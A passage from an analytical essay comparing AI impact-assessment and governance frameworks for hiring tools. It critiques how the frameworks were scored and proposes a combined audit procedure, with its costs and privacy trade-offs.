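- Only two asked about risks that remain after a safeguard or that the safeguard itself creates. Amsterdam's correction for nationality, which widened the gap for full-time parents, is an example of the second kind.
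- All 13 frameworks with a defined procedure relied on questionnaires or checklists, so the results depended heavily on the assessor's own judgement.

Xia and colleagues based the last criticism on the design of the questionnaires, before the Norwegian trial of ALTAI showed how far assessors could disagree. Their mapping does not measure such disagreement, or whether any framework changed a decision. They also call for a layered, connected and adaptable framework. They do not score it against the other 16, but they designed several of its features to address weaknesses they had found in those frameworks.

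Chaturvedi and colleagues do score their own proposal. They compare it with fourteen other governance instruments, including NIST's framework and the three-layer audit scheme, on seven criteria:

- separate layers, each with its own accountable party
- human oversight
- cybersecurity
- links to regulation
- adaptation to different sectors
- a plan for putting it into practice
- criteria for evaluating it

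Their own framework is the only one that fully meets all seven. The three-layer audit scheme fully meets the one on separate layers and partly meets two others. Theirs is also the only entry with full marks in a second table, which compares surveys of the field.

Chaturvedi and colleagues acknowledge that one person did the scoring and that nobody has validated any of the fifteen frameworks in deployment, including theirs. A second rater would help, but not with the main problem, which is that they took the criteria from gaps they had found in the literature and then designed their framework to fill those gaps. Their framework could therefore hardly have scored badly. The table also omits ALTAI, Canada's questionnaire and ISO/IEC 42005, which makes it less useful to an organisation choosing an assessment list.

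*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) likewise assesses five frameworks against a sixteen-part scheme that Ruan adapted from sociology, and finds the frameworks insufficient for governing networks of AI agents.

Researchers could compare the frameworks more fairly with data like those from pymetrics. They would need to assign several teams to each framework, because a good result from a single team might reflect the team's skill rather than the framework. Every team would get the same files on 20 positions, ten of which the researchers already know show adverse impact. The researchers would count how many of the ten each team found, how many false alarms it raised, and how long it took. This test would cover only one kind of harm, but its criteria would not come from any framework's designers.

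### Combining lists and layers

Lists and layers can make up for some of each other's weaknesses, because a list gives people specific questions and layers show who is in a position to answer them. Xia and colleagues argue that a general question is useful only if a concrete method supports it at a lower level. For example, an employer's answer to ALTAI's question about bias would be more useful if the employer had to attach the ratio for each position.

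They also want assessments to order questions so that one team's answer determines what the next team has to examine. Of the 16 frameworks they studied, only ALTAI did this to some extent, because its website can change later questions based on earlier answers.

For a shared hiring tool, a combined procedure might work like this:

1. The vendor calculates the ratio for every position and sends each employer its own results.
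2. Each employer completes a list about how it uses the tool. It attaches the ratios and says whether anyone reviews the applicants whom the tool does not recommend.
3. An independent auditor recalculates a sample of the ratios and checks that the vendor has not merged positions.
4. The vendor reports to a regulator how often its models reject people for every position they apply to, and how often independent decisions would do so.
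5. If the gap is large, the regulator investigates possible remedies. The vendor could let people replay the games sooner, or employers could interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom the tool did not recommend.

The first three steps use familiar methods, but someone must have the power to insist on them. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that a deployer has no authority over its supplier and can only negotiate a contract, choose another supplier or rely on the law. A large employer might obtain the ratios in one of these ways. No employer has much reason to pay for the fourth step, which mostly benefits applicants it has already rejected, so the law probably has to require it.

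A single vendor's report would also not show which people several vendors reject. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models from different companies can reject the same people, especially when the models share training data or other components. Finding these people would require linking vendors' records.

### What the combination would cost

Staff time depends mainly on how often people complete the list. If it takes 20 hours, completing it once for each of the 156 employers would take 3,120 hours, and completing it once for each of the 1,746 positions would take 34,920. Software can calculate all the ratios from records the vendor already keeps, so it makes sense to test every position automatically and ask people to complete the list once per employer. An employer would then need to look more closely only at positions that fail.

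The 20 hours are invented because nobody has good figures. Chaturvedi and colleagues regard the main types of instrument as complementary: the AI Act has legal force, NIST's framework gives operational detail, an organisation can obtain certification under ISO's management standard, and sector rules fit local conditions. In principle, one set of records could serve all of them, but none of the 122 studies they reviewed measured the cost of designing and auditing such a combination. ISO/IEC 42005 includes an annex on aligning its assessment with others, which may reduce duplication, but an organisation would still have to check that the shared answers fit each purpose.

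Applicants also lose some privacy, because the first step requires their race and the fourth requires an ID that stays the same from job to job. A leak of these records could do more damage than a leak from one employer. The vendor could keep the individual records and report only totals, but the regulator would then need to carry out occasional inspections to check the totals.

Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage vendors from sharing data and from collecting the information on race needed to calculate the ratios. A legal duty would remove the vendor's choice but add to European requirements that Raposo already considers excessive. Legislators could limit the burden by applying the fourth step only to vendors with many customers, since a tool that only one employer uses cannot by itself cause rejection across employers.
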